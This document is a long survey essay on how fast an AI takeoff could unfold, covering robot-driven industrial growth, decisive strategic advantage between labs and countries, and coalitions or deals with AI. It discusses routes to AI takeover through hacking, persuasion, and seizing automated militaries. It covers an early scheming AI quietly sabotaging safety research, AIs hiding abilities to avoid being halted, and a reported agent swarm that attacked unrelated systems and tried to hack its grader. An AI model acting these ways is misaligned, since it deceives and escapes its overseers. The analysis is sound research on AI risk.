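Factories could multiply much faster than they do today if robots could staff them. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviewed economists' models and found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, but automating research alone might not.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they describe as rough, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to begin by directing human workers. It could watch through phone cameras, advise each worker and coordinate whole factories. They guess that this would double what each worker produces and triple the output of the average firm. Office workers moving into manual jobs would double output again, for a total gain of about tenfold.

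The threefold gain from better-run firms looks high. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 3* cites US data in which a factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average one, and attributes only about a third of that difference to things AI could fix, such as poor management. Fixing them would raise the average factory's output by about 17% for the same inputs. The two estimates measure productivity somewhat differently, but not enough to explain the whole gap.

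Fully automated factories would come next. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long robots and their factories would take to double in number. First, US manufacturers in 2022 produced goods worth about half as much as the equipment and buildings they used, so the sector could reproduce its equipment and buildings in about two years, or in one year or less if AI ran it better. Second, a $100,000 robot that did the work of six laborers would pay for itself in five months, but having to build new factories too would lengthen the doubling time to about a year. Elsewhere, they put the doubling time at "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

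They expect one to five doublings before robots become cheap enough for the growth rate to double. If it took three doublings, and the first lasted a year, the number of robots would grow about 500-fold in a little over four years, and the next doubling would take about six weeks. The doubling time might eventually fall to days, since fruit flies can double their numbers that quickly. Epoch AI considers such comparisons weak evidence on their own, and making more robots, unlike breeding fruit flies, requires building chip factories.

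### Several years to the first doubling

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that if robots and AI did all the work, these industries could double in size about once a year by building copies of themselves, with no new technology. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and has no workers for extra factories.

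But today's economy could not start growing at that rate, because it produces too many restaurant meals and too few machine tools. According to Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, energy production, which everything else depends on, could not double within two years of full automation even if the economy invested everything it could spare. With realistic construction times and rates of saving, the first doubling would take four or five years and the next about half as long. So although Binder says a two-year head start means four times the production, it would mean less than twice as much energy in the first two years after full automation.

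Part 3 finds that doubling times could fall to between four and eight months if producers chose the existing methods best suited to cheap robot labor. Construction delays then matter more, because an economy that doubles every six months quadruples while a factory that takes a year to build is under construction. Readers of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* also asked whether advanced chips would limit growth. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment needed. One reader still thought they could become the bottleneck after a few doublings.

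*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) bases its estimates on actual supply chains. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Existing output of precision gears would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million if gear production expanded quickly. Even ten million robots working around the clock would replace only about 30 million people, while billions do physical work. These figures assume ordinary human managers, and superhuman ones might increase production faster.

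In an interview summarized in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, Cotra gives a shorter estimate. She thinks AI better than the top human experts could run chip factories, make repairs and gather raw materials without human labor within one or two years. That could happen before the whole economy doubled, because a small self-sufficient sector would be enough. Her estimate still looks optimistic if new factories take most of a year and the robots to staff them don't exist yet.

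### The case for slow diffusion

Even technology that works can take decades to spread. Economist Tyler Cowen's *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) starts from cost disease, the tendency of less productive industries to become a larger share of the economy. Much of US output now comes from government and subsidized sectors, which Cowen expects to adopt AI slowly and use it badly. According to a description of one of his talks, quoted in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), human bottlenecks will limit AI to raising growth from about 2% to 2.5%. The economy would then double in 28 years instead of 35. A paper by the economist Jones suggests that the effect on growth could stay modest for a couple of decades, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

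In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect the transformation to take decades. Factories had to reorganize before they got much out of electricity, and organizations may have to do the same for AI. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI Normal Technology*, add that slow adoption slows invention, because AI has used up what it can learn from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades.

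According to his slides, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He estimates that this raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about a quarter more productive. Even if AI had done all that work instantly, it would have saved at most 3.5% of working time. Those figures probably understate use in 2026, now that AI agents can do longer tasks.

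More recent evidence is mixed. World economic growth has not picked up yet, which is what Cowen would expect. But Binder notes that generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did, and Claude came to lead far more of Anthropic's research work within six months. An organization can evidently change very quickly if it understands AI, works mostly on computers and has a strong reason to hurry, but most of the economy meets none of those conditions.

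Binder replies that expensive babysitters and slow hospitals can't stop robot factories from multiplying, because those factories need neither. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers could move from the other 19, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labor. This reply is a good answer to cost disease, and national growth of 2.5% could coexist for some time with a small, very fast-growing robot industry. The reply is a weaker answer to Narayanan, because Binder assumes that AI can already do everything people can. If AI has to learn many jobs through years of use, slow adoption would delay the point at which Binder's calculation begins.

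### Routes to power without new industry

The world already has weapons, computer networks and governments, so a shift in power needn't wait for robot factories.

Attacks on computer networks depend least on the physical world. An AI could steal secrets or money, or disable a rival's equipment, as fast as the networks allowed. Binder reports that, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government temporarily restricted its export because of such models' hacking abilities. Hacking could shorten the first stage of a takeover from years to weeks or less. But breaking into a system doesn't guarantee lasting control of whatever it runs, and sabotage can cripple a country without making its people obey. Owners can disconnect machines, operate them by hand or restore them from backups, and defenders can use AI to find the same flaws first.

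Persuasion would let an AI, or the people behind it, act through others. It could convince or pay someone with a key to open a door instead of building a robot to do it. Winning over a few senior officials could matter more than building a new factory and take far less time. But people can be slow to decide. They sleep, consult colleagues and wait for elections, and they may distrust a message because it comes from an AI. Rivals can make their own case, and if a plan depends on many people, any of them could expose it.

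The shortest route is through weapons and institutions that AI already helps to run. If an army had handed over its drones, communications and supplies to AI, taking control might require little more than new instructions. Binder points out that rulers have always needed people as soldiers and taxpayers, which gives those people some power over their rulers. Automation weakens that power. This route depends on how much people have already handed over, and whether they can still refuse an order or shut a system down. Slow adoption makes a takeover harder, because nobody can seize an institution through AI it doesn't use. But armies that fear falling behind may adopt AI sooner than hospitals do.

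Holding on to power is harder for an AI acting alone than for a government or company using AI. A government can keep employing people to run power stations and replace broken chips. An AI without human allies would need to coerce or deceive those workers until robots could do their jobs, which might take one or two years on Cotra's estimate and longer on the supply-chain figures. Until then, the workers could stop the AI if they knew what was happening and could act together.

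## How short a takeoff must be for one side to gain a decisive lead

Suppose one project reaches superintelligence three months before its closest rival. If the takeoff lasts six weeks, the leader finishes before the rival has started, but if it lasts five years, the rival has nearly finished by the time the leader does. The size of the lead therefore depends on how the length of the takeoff compares with the rival's *lag*, which is how much later the rival reaches each level of capability.

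A lead is decisive if the leader could impose its will on everyone else. People who study AI risk call this a *decisive strategic advantage*. An actor can have one without using it, and it can be hard to tell afterwards whether the actor had one. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not try to use them to rule the world.

### Finishing before the next project starts

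According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom argued that a faster takeoff makes a single winner more likely. The leading project in a technology has often been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A takeoff of days or weeks would be shorter than that lead, so one project would probably finish before any other began. If takeoff took decades, many projects would have time to start.

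The table shows what happens if the rival starts later but follows the same path as the leader. The last two columns assume that takeoff consists of ten doublings in the level of software. In the steady version, every doubling takes equally long, and in the accelerating version, each takes 0.71 times as long as the one before.

| Takeoff | Rival's lag | Rival's position when the leader finishes | Leader's software advantage, steady | Leader's software advantage, accelerating |
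| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six weeks | 3 months | Starts in seven weeks | 1,024 times | 1,024 times |
| Six weeks | 9 months | Starts in over seven months | 1,024 times | 1,024 times |
| Nine months | 3 months | Six months in | 10 times | 128 times |
| Nine months | 9 months | Just starting | 1,024 times | 1,024 times |
| Five years | 3 months | 57 months in | 1.4 times | 6.5 times |
| Five years | 9 months | 51 months in | 2.8 times | 32 times |

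If the takeoff is shorter than the lag between the two projects, the leader finishes before the rival starts. But Bostrom also pointed out that a rival can start before the leader finishes and still end up far behind, because most of the progress in an accelerating takeoff comes late. When the leader finishes a nine-month takeoff, a rival three months behind has had six of the nine months it needs, but if progress accelerates as in the table, it has completed only three of the ten doublings.

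Better software doesn't necessarily make one side more powerful, because its rival may have more chips. A rival with ten times as many chips could offset a tenfold advantage in efficiency by running more copies, at least for work that more copies can do, but it would struggle to offset a 128-fold advantage.

### The same lag at a faster pace

A lag that stays the same in months can become a much larger gap in ability. If everyone's progress speeds up tenfold and a rival is still three months behind, it is behind by what used to be 30 months of progress. That is roughly the time between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025.

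The same thing happens when cars speed up to join a highway. If one car stays three seconds behind another, the distance between them grows from 30 meters at 10 meters per second to 90 meters at 30 meters per second.

In principle, then, a takeoff could last several times longer than the rival's lag and still leave one side far ahead. Kokotajlo made the best-known argument for this, but later found a serious mistake in it.

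### Why a takeoff of years might be enough

In 2019 many people thought that only a very fast takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disagreed. He assumed, as Christiano had suggested, that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he put the chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over the world at 30% or more. His argument has four steps:

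1. For much of the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world.
2. If technology advances 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.
4. An AI project could keep its discoveries secret long enough to maintain such a lead.

Most of the historical evidence concerns the first step. Steamships with iron hulls made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete about a decade later. In a dogfight, planes 30 years newer than their opponents could keep shooting them down until they ran out of ammunition. The great powers of 1910 could each have taken over most of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers hadn't resisted. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the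 entire world of 1910.

For the fourth step, he pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build a bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, because people smuggled out plans and expertise. But a whole economy can leak in many more ways than one company can.

He also answered the objection that a project would have to invent more than the rest of the world combined. The leading project can use every public discovery and its own secret ones, while its rivals can't use its secrets. It can therefore have the most advanced technology while making only a small share of all discoveries.

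The German example is less convincing than it sounds because the Germany of 1939 depended on foreign trade. One critic argued that its tanks would have run out of fuel in a world that couldn't produce enough. Another objection is that the figure of 30 years comes from great powers, which already controlled a large part of the world. A company that spends $1 billion a year is about a hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés conquered Mexico with far fewer resources than the empire he defeated, though he had many local allies.

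### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo mistakenly assumed that a lead measured in time would last. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused how many ideas a project keeps secret with how long its rivals need to catch up.

Suppose a company has 100 secret ideas, and its rival gets 100 new ideas a year. The company is one year ahead. Now suppose public research speeds up and gives everyone 1,000 new ideas a year. The rival can now match the company's 100 secret ideas in about five weeks, so the company would need 1,000 secret ideas to remain a year ahead.

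Kokotajlo compares shared progress to a strong wind pushing two cars, one ahead of the other. If 90% of the leading car's acceleration comes from the wind, the distance between the cars grows only slightly as they speed up, and the number of seconds between them shrinks dramatically. So a three-month lag becomes a gap of 30 months' progress only if the rival has to make most of that progress itself.

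Kokotajlo still thought one side could gain a decisive advantage in a takeoff lasting several years if research was concentrated enough. He guessed that a single company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start would probably be enough. He thought a company, perhaps already controlled by its own AI, was more likely to take over the US government through lobbying and activism than to go to war with it.

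This correction is more damaging if the whole economy drives the takeoff than if AI research inside a few companies does. If a company's own AI does most of its research and nobody outside sees the results, most of the company's acceleration comes from its own research.

### Selling, copying and stealing

Companies normally sell their technology, which helps spread it. In a note for Grace's guide, Christiano argued that a small group that keeps an invention to itself usually falls behind, because the rest of the world does far more research. A team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. By the same reasoning, a company spending $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain. But he accepted that a major country could pull ahead of the others and easily win a war.

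Secrecy also becomes harder to maintain as the economy speeds up. If the world economy doubled every year, a fixed sum from investors would fall to an eighth of its original share of the economy after three years. A company would find it hard to forgo sales for that long to keep its work secret. It could easily do so for six weeks, or for several years if AI progress accelerated before the economy did.

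A company can also sell access to its AI without revealing how it works. But rivals can train their own models on the AI's answers, a technique called *distillation*. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports increasingly sophisticated use of American models in this way, based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

American companies have begun to make distillation harder. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), this is partly why the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November target for a new flagship model. So part of a Chinese company's apparent speed depends on the companies it is chasing.

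Theft can close a gap much faster than distillation can. A rival that steals a finished model has the leader's technology immediately, if it has the chips to run it. Bostrom thought that even a project that could watch the leader closely might need months to change its approach. One reader of Grace's guide asked why such a project couldn't just run the leader's code. Another answered that the project might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit its computers.

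A stolen model also goes out of date faster during a takeoff. If progress is ten times faster than before, a model stolen a month ago is as far behind as a ten-month-old model used to be. The theft still narrows the gap, because the thief can use the model to speed up its own research, but the leader keeps improving its models in the meantime.

### How far behind rivals are

The leading American AI companies have very similar capabilities. Between February 5 and March 5, 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released models that scored 155.3, 156.6 and 157.7 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, the 2.4-point gap between Anthropic's model and OpenAI's equals about two months of progress. The gap is also smaller than the uncertainty in each score.

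*Open-weight models*, which anyone can download, are a little further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a proprietary model had first reached each open model's score. On December 3, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score of a model Anthropic had released 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

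Estimates for China differ much more:

- Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.
- Stanford University's AI Index says the gap "has effectively closed", as Business Today (2026) reported in April. The best American model led by only 2.7% in March.
- In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3 between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind on an index that favors coding and agents, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's broader one.

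Most of these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. A takeoff depends more on how long the rival will need to get where the leader is now. This forward-looking lag can be much longer than the backward-looking one if the leader has just moved ahead quickly. The July analysis estimated that Moonshot and Z.AI would each match Claude Mythos Preview almost nine months after its launch.

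Moonshot seems to have matched Mythos Preview sooner, seven months after its launch. By November 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 on the index Raschka uses, and Fable 5 scores about the same as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. The comparison is rough because the two indexes measure different things.

The gap may now grow. Since November 19, the United States has restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centers. People familiar with Moonshot told the Business Times that completely losing this access could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from six months to a year or more. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports a possible lag of up to nine months.

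Whether a takeoff is sudden therefore depends on which rival the leader is compared with. If takeoff lasted six months, an American company two months behind would be two-thirds of the way through when the leader finished, while a Chinese company nine months behind wouldn't have started. Most forecasts for the length of the last part of takeoff range from a few months to about three years, so few are short enough for the leader to finish before its closest American competitor starts.

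### Models that outsiders can't see

All these comparisons use models that companies have announced. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview starting on February 24, six weeks before the company announced it on April 7. The shortest takeoff in the table could begin and end in that time without an outsider seeing a new model. The public couldn't use a model of similar strength until Fable 5 came out in June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview.

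Delays like this can make the lag look shorter than it is. If Anthropic's employees also had six weeks with the model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched, the true lag would be about four and a half months instead of three. But rivals also hold back models, so the measured lag is off only by the difference between the delays.

Secrecy can also make the real lag longer. Competitors can't distill a model they can't use, and they may not learn that a method works until its inventor releases something based on it. A company that stopped releasing its best models would therefore move the field closer to the case where each company has to rely on its own research.

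*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. Its question is how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. If much of China's progress comes from American models, that progress would slow down too, and the gap would close less quickly than the current lag suggests.

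### What a rival can do while it is behind

A trailing country doesn't need to catch up if it can deter an attack or stop the leader from finishing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might easily defeat a country with today's AI but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. The leader might have to be at level 30 on some scale of capability while its competitors were at level 15.

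*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who reaches a different conclusion about short leads. He finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion. The two claims are compatible, because a few months would be a large lead in capability if progress were fast enough.

Nuclear weapons make a decisive lead even harder to gain. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that AI would give one country a decisive military advantage only if it undermined other countries' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Better drones would not be enough if a rival could still destroy the leading country's cities. The leading country would have to find or disable nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons, or persuade the rival's government not to use them. Methods that need no new industry, such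 as hacking, could make this faster, but trying it would still be dangerous.

Rivals who learn of a dangerous project early can also interfere with it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each country would know that if it tried to build superintelligence, others would sabotage the project, with anything from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers. The three expect sabotage to delay a project by months.

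If the leader is three months ahead, a three-month delay would let the rival catch up. But the rival has to notice the project, decide it is dangerous and act before it finishes. In a six-week takeoff there would hardly be time to do all that from scratch, so the rival would need to have plans ready beforehand. In a five-year takeoff there would be time for many attempts, but also for the leader to harden or hide its data centers.

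Mowshowitz doubts that such a deterrent exists by default in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. He argues that it would require each side to believe that the other takes superintelligence seriously and will risk escalation to stop it. Countries have rarely taken such risks, and North Korea got nuclear weapons because nobody was willing to do what was needed to prevent it. Superintelligence is also harder to recognize than a bomb. He expects human saboteurs to become less useful as AI does more of the work and checks it for errors.

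A company's own government might also intervene. Bostrom thought that a powerful state that saw an intelligence explosion coming might monitor the projects or take them over, but that it might also miss the signs, especially if a small project had been secret from the start. A government that took over might end the competition between its country's companies and combine their chips, which would increase its lead over other countries.

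### Many AIs instead of one

The side that gains a decisive lead could be an AI, as well as a company or a country. Matthew Barnett doubts that an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, will take over the world by force. He put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within 50 years at perhaps 10%.

One of Barnett's reasons is competition. Wealth, military power and company revenue are unequally distributed, but one actor rarely has more than 80% of any of them. AIs from different companies would have different training, and even copies of the same model could develop different goals. Barnett expects AIs to gradually get better at cooperating, which would give people time to notice power becoming concentrated and respond.

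His other reason is that fighting is wasteful and risky. An AI that could win a war might still get more of what it wanted through trade and law. If people were too weak to threaten it, it would also have little to gain by defeating them.

Both arguments depend on speed. In a six-week takeoff, one company's AI could be far ahead of all the others before they could balance it, and gradual improvements in cooperation might happen within days. Critics also pointed out that people could remain a threat by building a competing AI, and that the losses from a war might be trivial to an AI that expected to control the solar system's resources afterwards.

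Another critic argued that an AI might attack because it expected its advantage to be temporary. People might soon replace it or learn to build AIs that were just as capable but better controlled. A peaceful deal would have to transfer a lot of power within a few years, and no existing institution can easily do that. For example, if AIs legally owned most of the world's capital but had no say in government, governments might tax or confiscate that capital.

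Barnett agreed that this was a real problem, and a stronger argument for a sudden, violent takeover than the others he had heard. He proposed building institutions flexible enough to give AIs legal rights before they had a reason to revolt. Countries have usually taken decades to extend rights to new groups of people.

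## Whether there would be time for coalitions or for people to merge with AI

A country or company that can't catch the leader alone might still stop it by joining others who are behind, making a deal with some of the AI systems, or giving its own people the abilities of AI. All of these would take time, and some would take much longer than the shorter takeoffs that forecasters consider possible.

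### How long agreements take

Governments act fastest when a single authority can forbid something. In March 2019 the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the model's second fatal crash. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 less than two weeks after a data leak. This year the US government restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Such an order could come in time even if a takeoff lasted only weeks, but it would not bind people outside that government's reach, and officials would have to know what to forbid.

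Laws usually take years to pass, but alarmed lawmakers can act much faster. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to get from first proposal to entry into force. In September 2008, the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the banks, and the president signed the law 13 days later.

Treaties are slower still, partly because any major power can refuse to join. After 13 years of UN talks about weapons that can attack with little or no human control, governments agreed in November 2026 to start developing rules, and gave themselves two years. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Even if negotiators meet the deadline, the process will have taken 15 years, and the rules may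 not be legally binding.

A fright can speed up treaties too. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958 but couldn't agree for years. Nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, they settled on a partial ban in a final round of talks that lasted less than two weeks. They could move that quickly because they had already spent five years arguing over drafts.

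Agreements between companies need fewer signatures. In 2023, seven AI companies announced voluntary safety commitments 11 weeks after the White House first called several of their chief executives to a meeting. Committing to slow down is a much greater sacrifice. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had still offered only an "early outline" of what a law might contain.

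### What people and AI could offer each other

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses coalitions with AI systems that secretly have goals of their own. In its fictional example, a company has an AI in March 2028 that has automated software engineering. The AI would like to take over but doesn't expect to succeed, so it mostly does its job and quietly sabotages safety research. In December the company deploys a more capable successor, which eventually takes over. The first AI probably gains nothing, because its successor is likely to have different goals.

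Under a deal, the company would pay money into a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. They might spend it on computing time for the AI to work out what it values, or on a cause it cares about. In return, the AI would demonstrate how it can deceive people, stop its sabotage, and report the security holes it knows about. The trustees would keep most of the money until people had tools good enough to check whether the AI had done what it agreed to do.

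An example with invented numbers shows why people and the early AI might both accept. Suppose the later AI has a 50% chance of taking over, the early AI has a 1% chance, and people have a 49% chance of staying in control. If the early AI helps people, the later AI's chance falls to 30% and people's chance rises to 70%. In return, the early AI gets 5% of all resources if people stay in control. Its expected share of resources rises from 1% to 3.5%, and people's rises from 49% to 66.5%.

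But if the early AI thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that people will keep their promise, the offer is worth less than 0.9% to it, and it does better to refuse. Redwood Research considers making such promises credible the main bottleneck. An AI can't sue anyone who breaks a contract, may forget the negotiation as soon as it ends, and knows that people sometimes train AIs on invented facts. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more hopeful about making promises credible. It puts the chance of a large and clearly recognizable range of acceptable terms at less than 80%.

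In Redwood Research's story, the time for a deal lasts nine months. Redwood guesses that an AI's chances of taking over improve drastically once it can do all AI research, and after that it has much less reason to accept a deal. If the time for a deal lasted only a few weeks, the company would need the foundation, the trustees and the money in place before it began.

Governments could also run out of time to make deals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes the United States and China agreeing to share future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. If each thinks it has an even chance of getting everything, both would find a guaranteed half attractive, but once one government is certain to win, it has little reason to sign.

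### When AI stops needing people

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a simple bargaining model to work out how long people could rely on being useful. If an AI doesn't care about people at all, they can stay as well off as they were before AI only if

share of resources people need < (1 − AI's independence) + cost of conflict

*Independence* is the fraction of the AI's output that it could produce without people. The *cost of conflict* is the fraction of its potential output that the AI would lose if bargaining failed and people fought back.

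Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive when people use them, so that people need only a tenth of the resources to live as well as before. If the AI would lose 30% of its output without people, it loses less by leaving them that tenth. If it would lose only 5%, the same is true only if people can also destroy more than another 5% of its output. That gets harder as the AI grows, because damage equal to 20% of its potential output would be only 2% after that output rose tenfold.

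People whose help an AI needs won't necessarily get good terms for it. If the AI can get the same help from several groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without an agreement. A person or group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, keeps more leverage, but the benefits go to them and not to people in general.

Bargaining is harder when an AI is becoming more powerful, because it can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is strong enough to break them. People might therefore stop its development even if both sides would have gained from continuing on the agreed terms. Mohseni recommends that, while people can still halt development, they create ways to bind AI to future terms. A rule that halts AI whenever it becomes too capable could backfire, because it gives even a well-meaning AI a reason to hide its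 abilities.

The model assumes that AI will become more independent but doesn't show how quickly. If even a superintelligent AI needed human workers until robots could replace them, people could keep some leverage for a year or more after the software takeoff ended.

One way to use that time would be to give AIs a legal stake in peace. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) proposes legal rights for AIs that can pursue long-term plans of their own. According to a commentary from the research institute LawAI, these would be rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain harms, much like those of corporations. An AI that expects to profit from years of trade has a reason not to attack its trading partners. Mohseni objects that the reason disappears once people have nothing left to sell, and points out that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs for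 this reason.

Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get everything it wants without taking anything people have. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI would compete with people for land, energy and materials. An AI with open-ended goals probably would, and it could outbid people for these resources without starting a war.

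### AIs that combine with one another

Playing AIs off against one another, as small countries sometimes do with large ones, won't work well if AIs find it easier to unite with each other than with people. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* suggests that AIs could merge their goals. If one AI wanted to build telescopes and an equally powerful one wanted to build ships, they could replace themselves with a single AI that wanted both equally, so neither would have to trust the other's promises.

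Robin Hanson once hoped that AIs would respect human property because they would need the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. But AIs that could merge with each other would not need those laws. An AI that lets people switch it off might also be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put the safer AI at a disadvantage.

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* doubts all this. Modern AIs may have no explicit list of goals to combine, and inspecting another AI's code may reveal about as much as a brain scan reveals about a person. AIs would also have trouble testing each other in simulations, for the same reasons people do. One reply was that they could negotiate a compromise and train a joint successor without writing their goals down. Another was that in a very fast takeoff, most of the AIs might be near-copies of each other. The post's author thought even near-copies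 might end up working for whichever people had created them.

Copies of an AI have already cooperated in ways nobody asked for. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident this year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the system grading it. This doesn't show that AIs from rival companies would unite, but in a takeoff lasting weeks, only one company's AI might matter.

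AIs may not need to unite. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that the Spanish conquistadors conquered large parts of the Americas while fighting each other.

### Teams of people and AI

"Merging with AI" can mean working closely with it through a screen, or connecting it to the brain. The first kind is already common. Researchers Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar divide each field of work into a human period, when people outperform AI, a *cyborg period*, when people and AI together outperform either alone, and an AI period, when people add nothing or get in the way.

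Cyborg periods vary greatly in length. In 2005, eight years after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, teams of people and programs could still beat the best programs. In Go, AI went from first beating a professional to beating the world's top player in only 19 months, so a cyborg period there can't have lasted long. AI research is in a cyborg period now, since Claude takes part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research work but does none of it with full autonomy. That period may end in 2027 if a superhuman AI researcher arrives that year, as Lifland and colleagues expect.

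How long a person and an AI working together can outperform the AI alone depends on how quickly AI improves and how much time the person takes. Suppose an AI needs ten hours for a piece of work, and an hour of checking by a person makes the result 20% more valuable. The team takes 11 hours and produces about 9% more value per hour than the AI would alone. If the AI then becomes 100 times as fast, it needs six minutes, but the check still takes an hour. The AI alone now produces about nine times as much value per hour as the team, even though the check still makes each result 20% more valuable.

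People could still insist on checking decisions where a mistake would be disastrous, such as whether to launch a weapon. But the checks would slow them down, and a rival that skipped them would have an advantage.

Kulveit and Hadshar think cyborg periods could be decisive even if they are short, because people with AI are more powerful than people have ever been, can see more clearly what advanced AI will be like, and are still making the decisions. A coalition has a much better chance if AI helps governments negotiate and verify agreements before it automates AI research. An AI could draft and translate a treaty overnight, but presidents and parliaments would still have to accept it.

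### Brain implants

Brain implants are developing on a different timescale. Neuralink, founded in 2016, put its first device in a person in January 2024. Two years later it reported 21 participants in its trials, mostly people with paralysis who use the device to control a computer. That is a doubling about every five and a half months. If that pace continued, a million people would have the implant by early 2033.

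So far, implants mainly restore lost abilities. In 2023, teams at Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco, reported devices that let people who could not speak intelligibly communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so these devices would not have helped a healthy person communicate faster.

A far faster connection might not help much either. Suppose a researcher spends a quarter of the day typing instructions and reading an AI's answers, and the rest thinking. An implant that made the exchange instantaneous would make the researcher only a third more productive. Making people better at thinking would require changing the brain itself, and nobody knows how to do that.

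Control is the more serious problem. If the AI did nearly all of the thinking, the person would mostly approve conclusions they couldn't check. Mohseni compares this to the history of mitochondria, which power our cells and descend from independent organisms. They have survived inside their hosts, but the host's nucleus now holds most of their genes, so the host controls them. One single-celled species lost its mitochondria altogether after it acquired a substitute for their work.

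A superintelligent AI might design far better brain implants within weeks. But people would have to trust the AI before letting it redesign their brains, so they couldn't rely on merging with it to make it trustworthy.

### What fits into weeks, months and years

| Response | Time it has taken or might take | Takeoff of weeks | Takeoff of months | Takeoff of years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
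| Emergency order by one government | Days to weeks | Possible | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary agreement between companies | 11 weeks in 2023 | Only if ready beforehand | Possible | Yes |
| National law | 13 days in one crisis, but usually years | Only with a draft ready and general alarm | Possible in a crisis | Yes |
| Treaty | Nine months after a crisis that followed years of talks, or more than a decade | No | Only if nearly finished beforehand | Possible |
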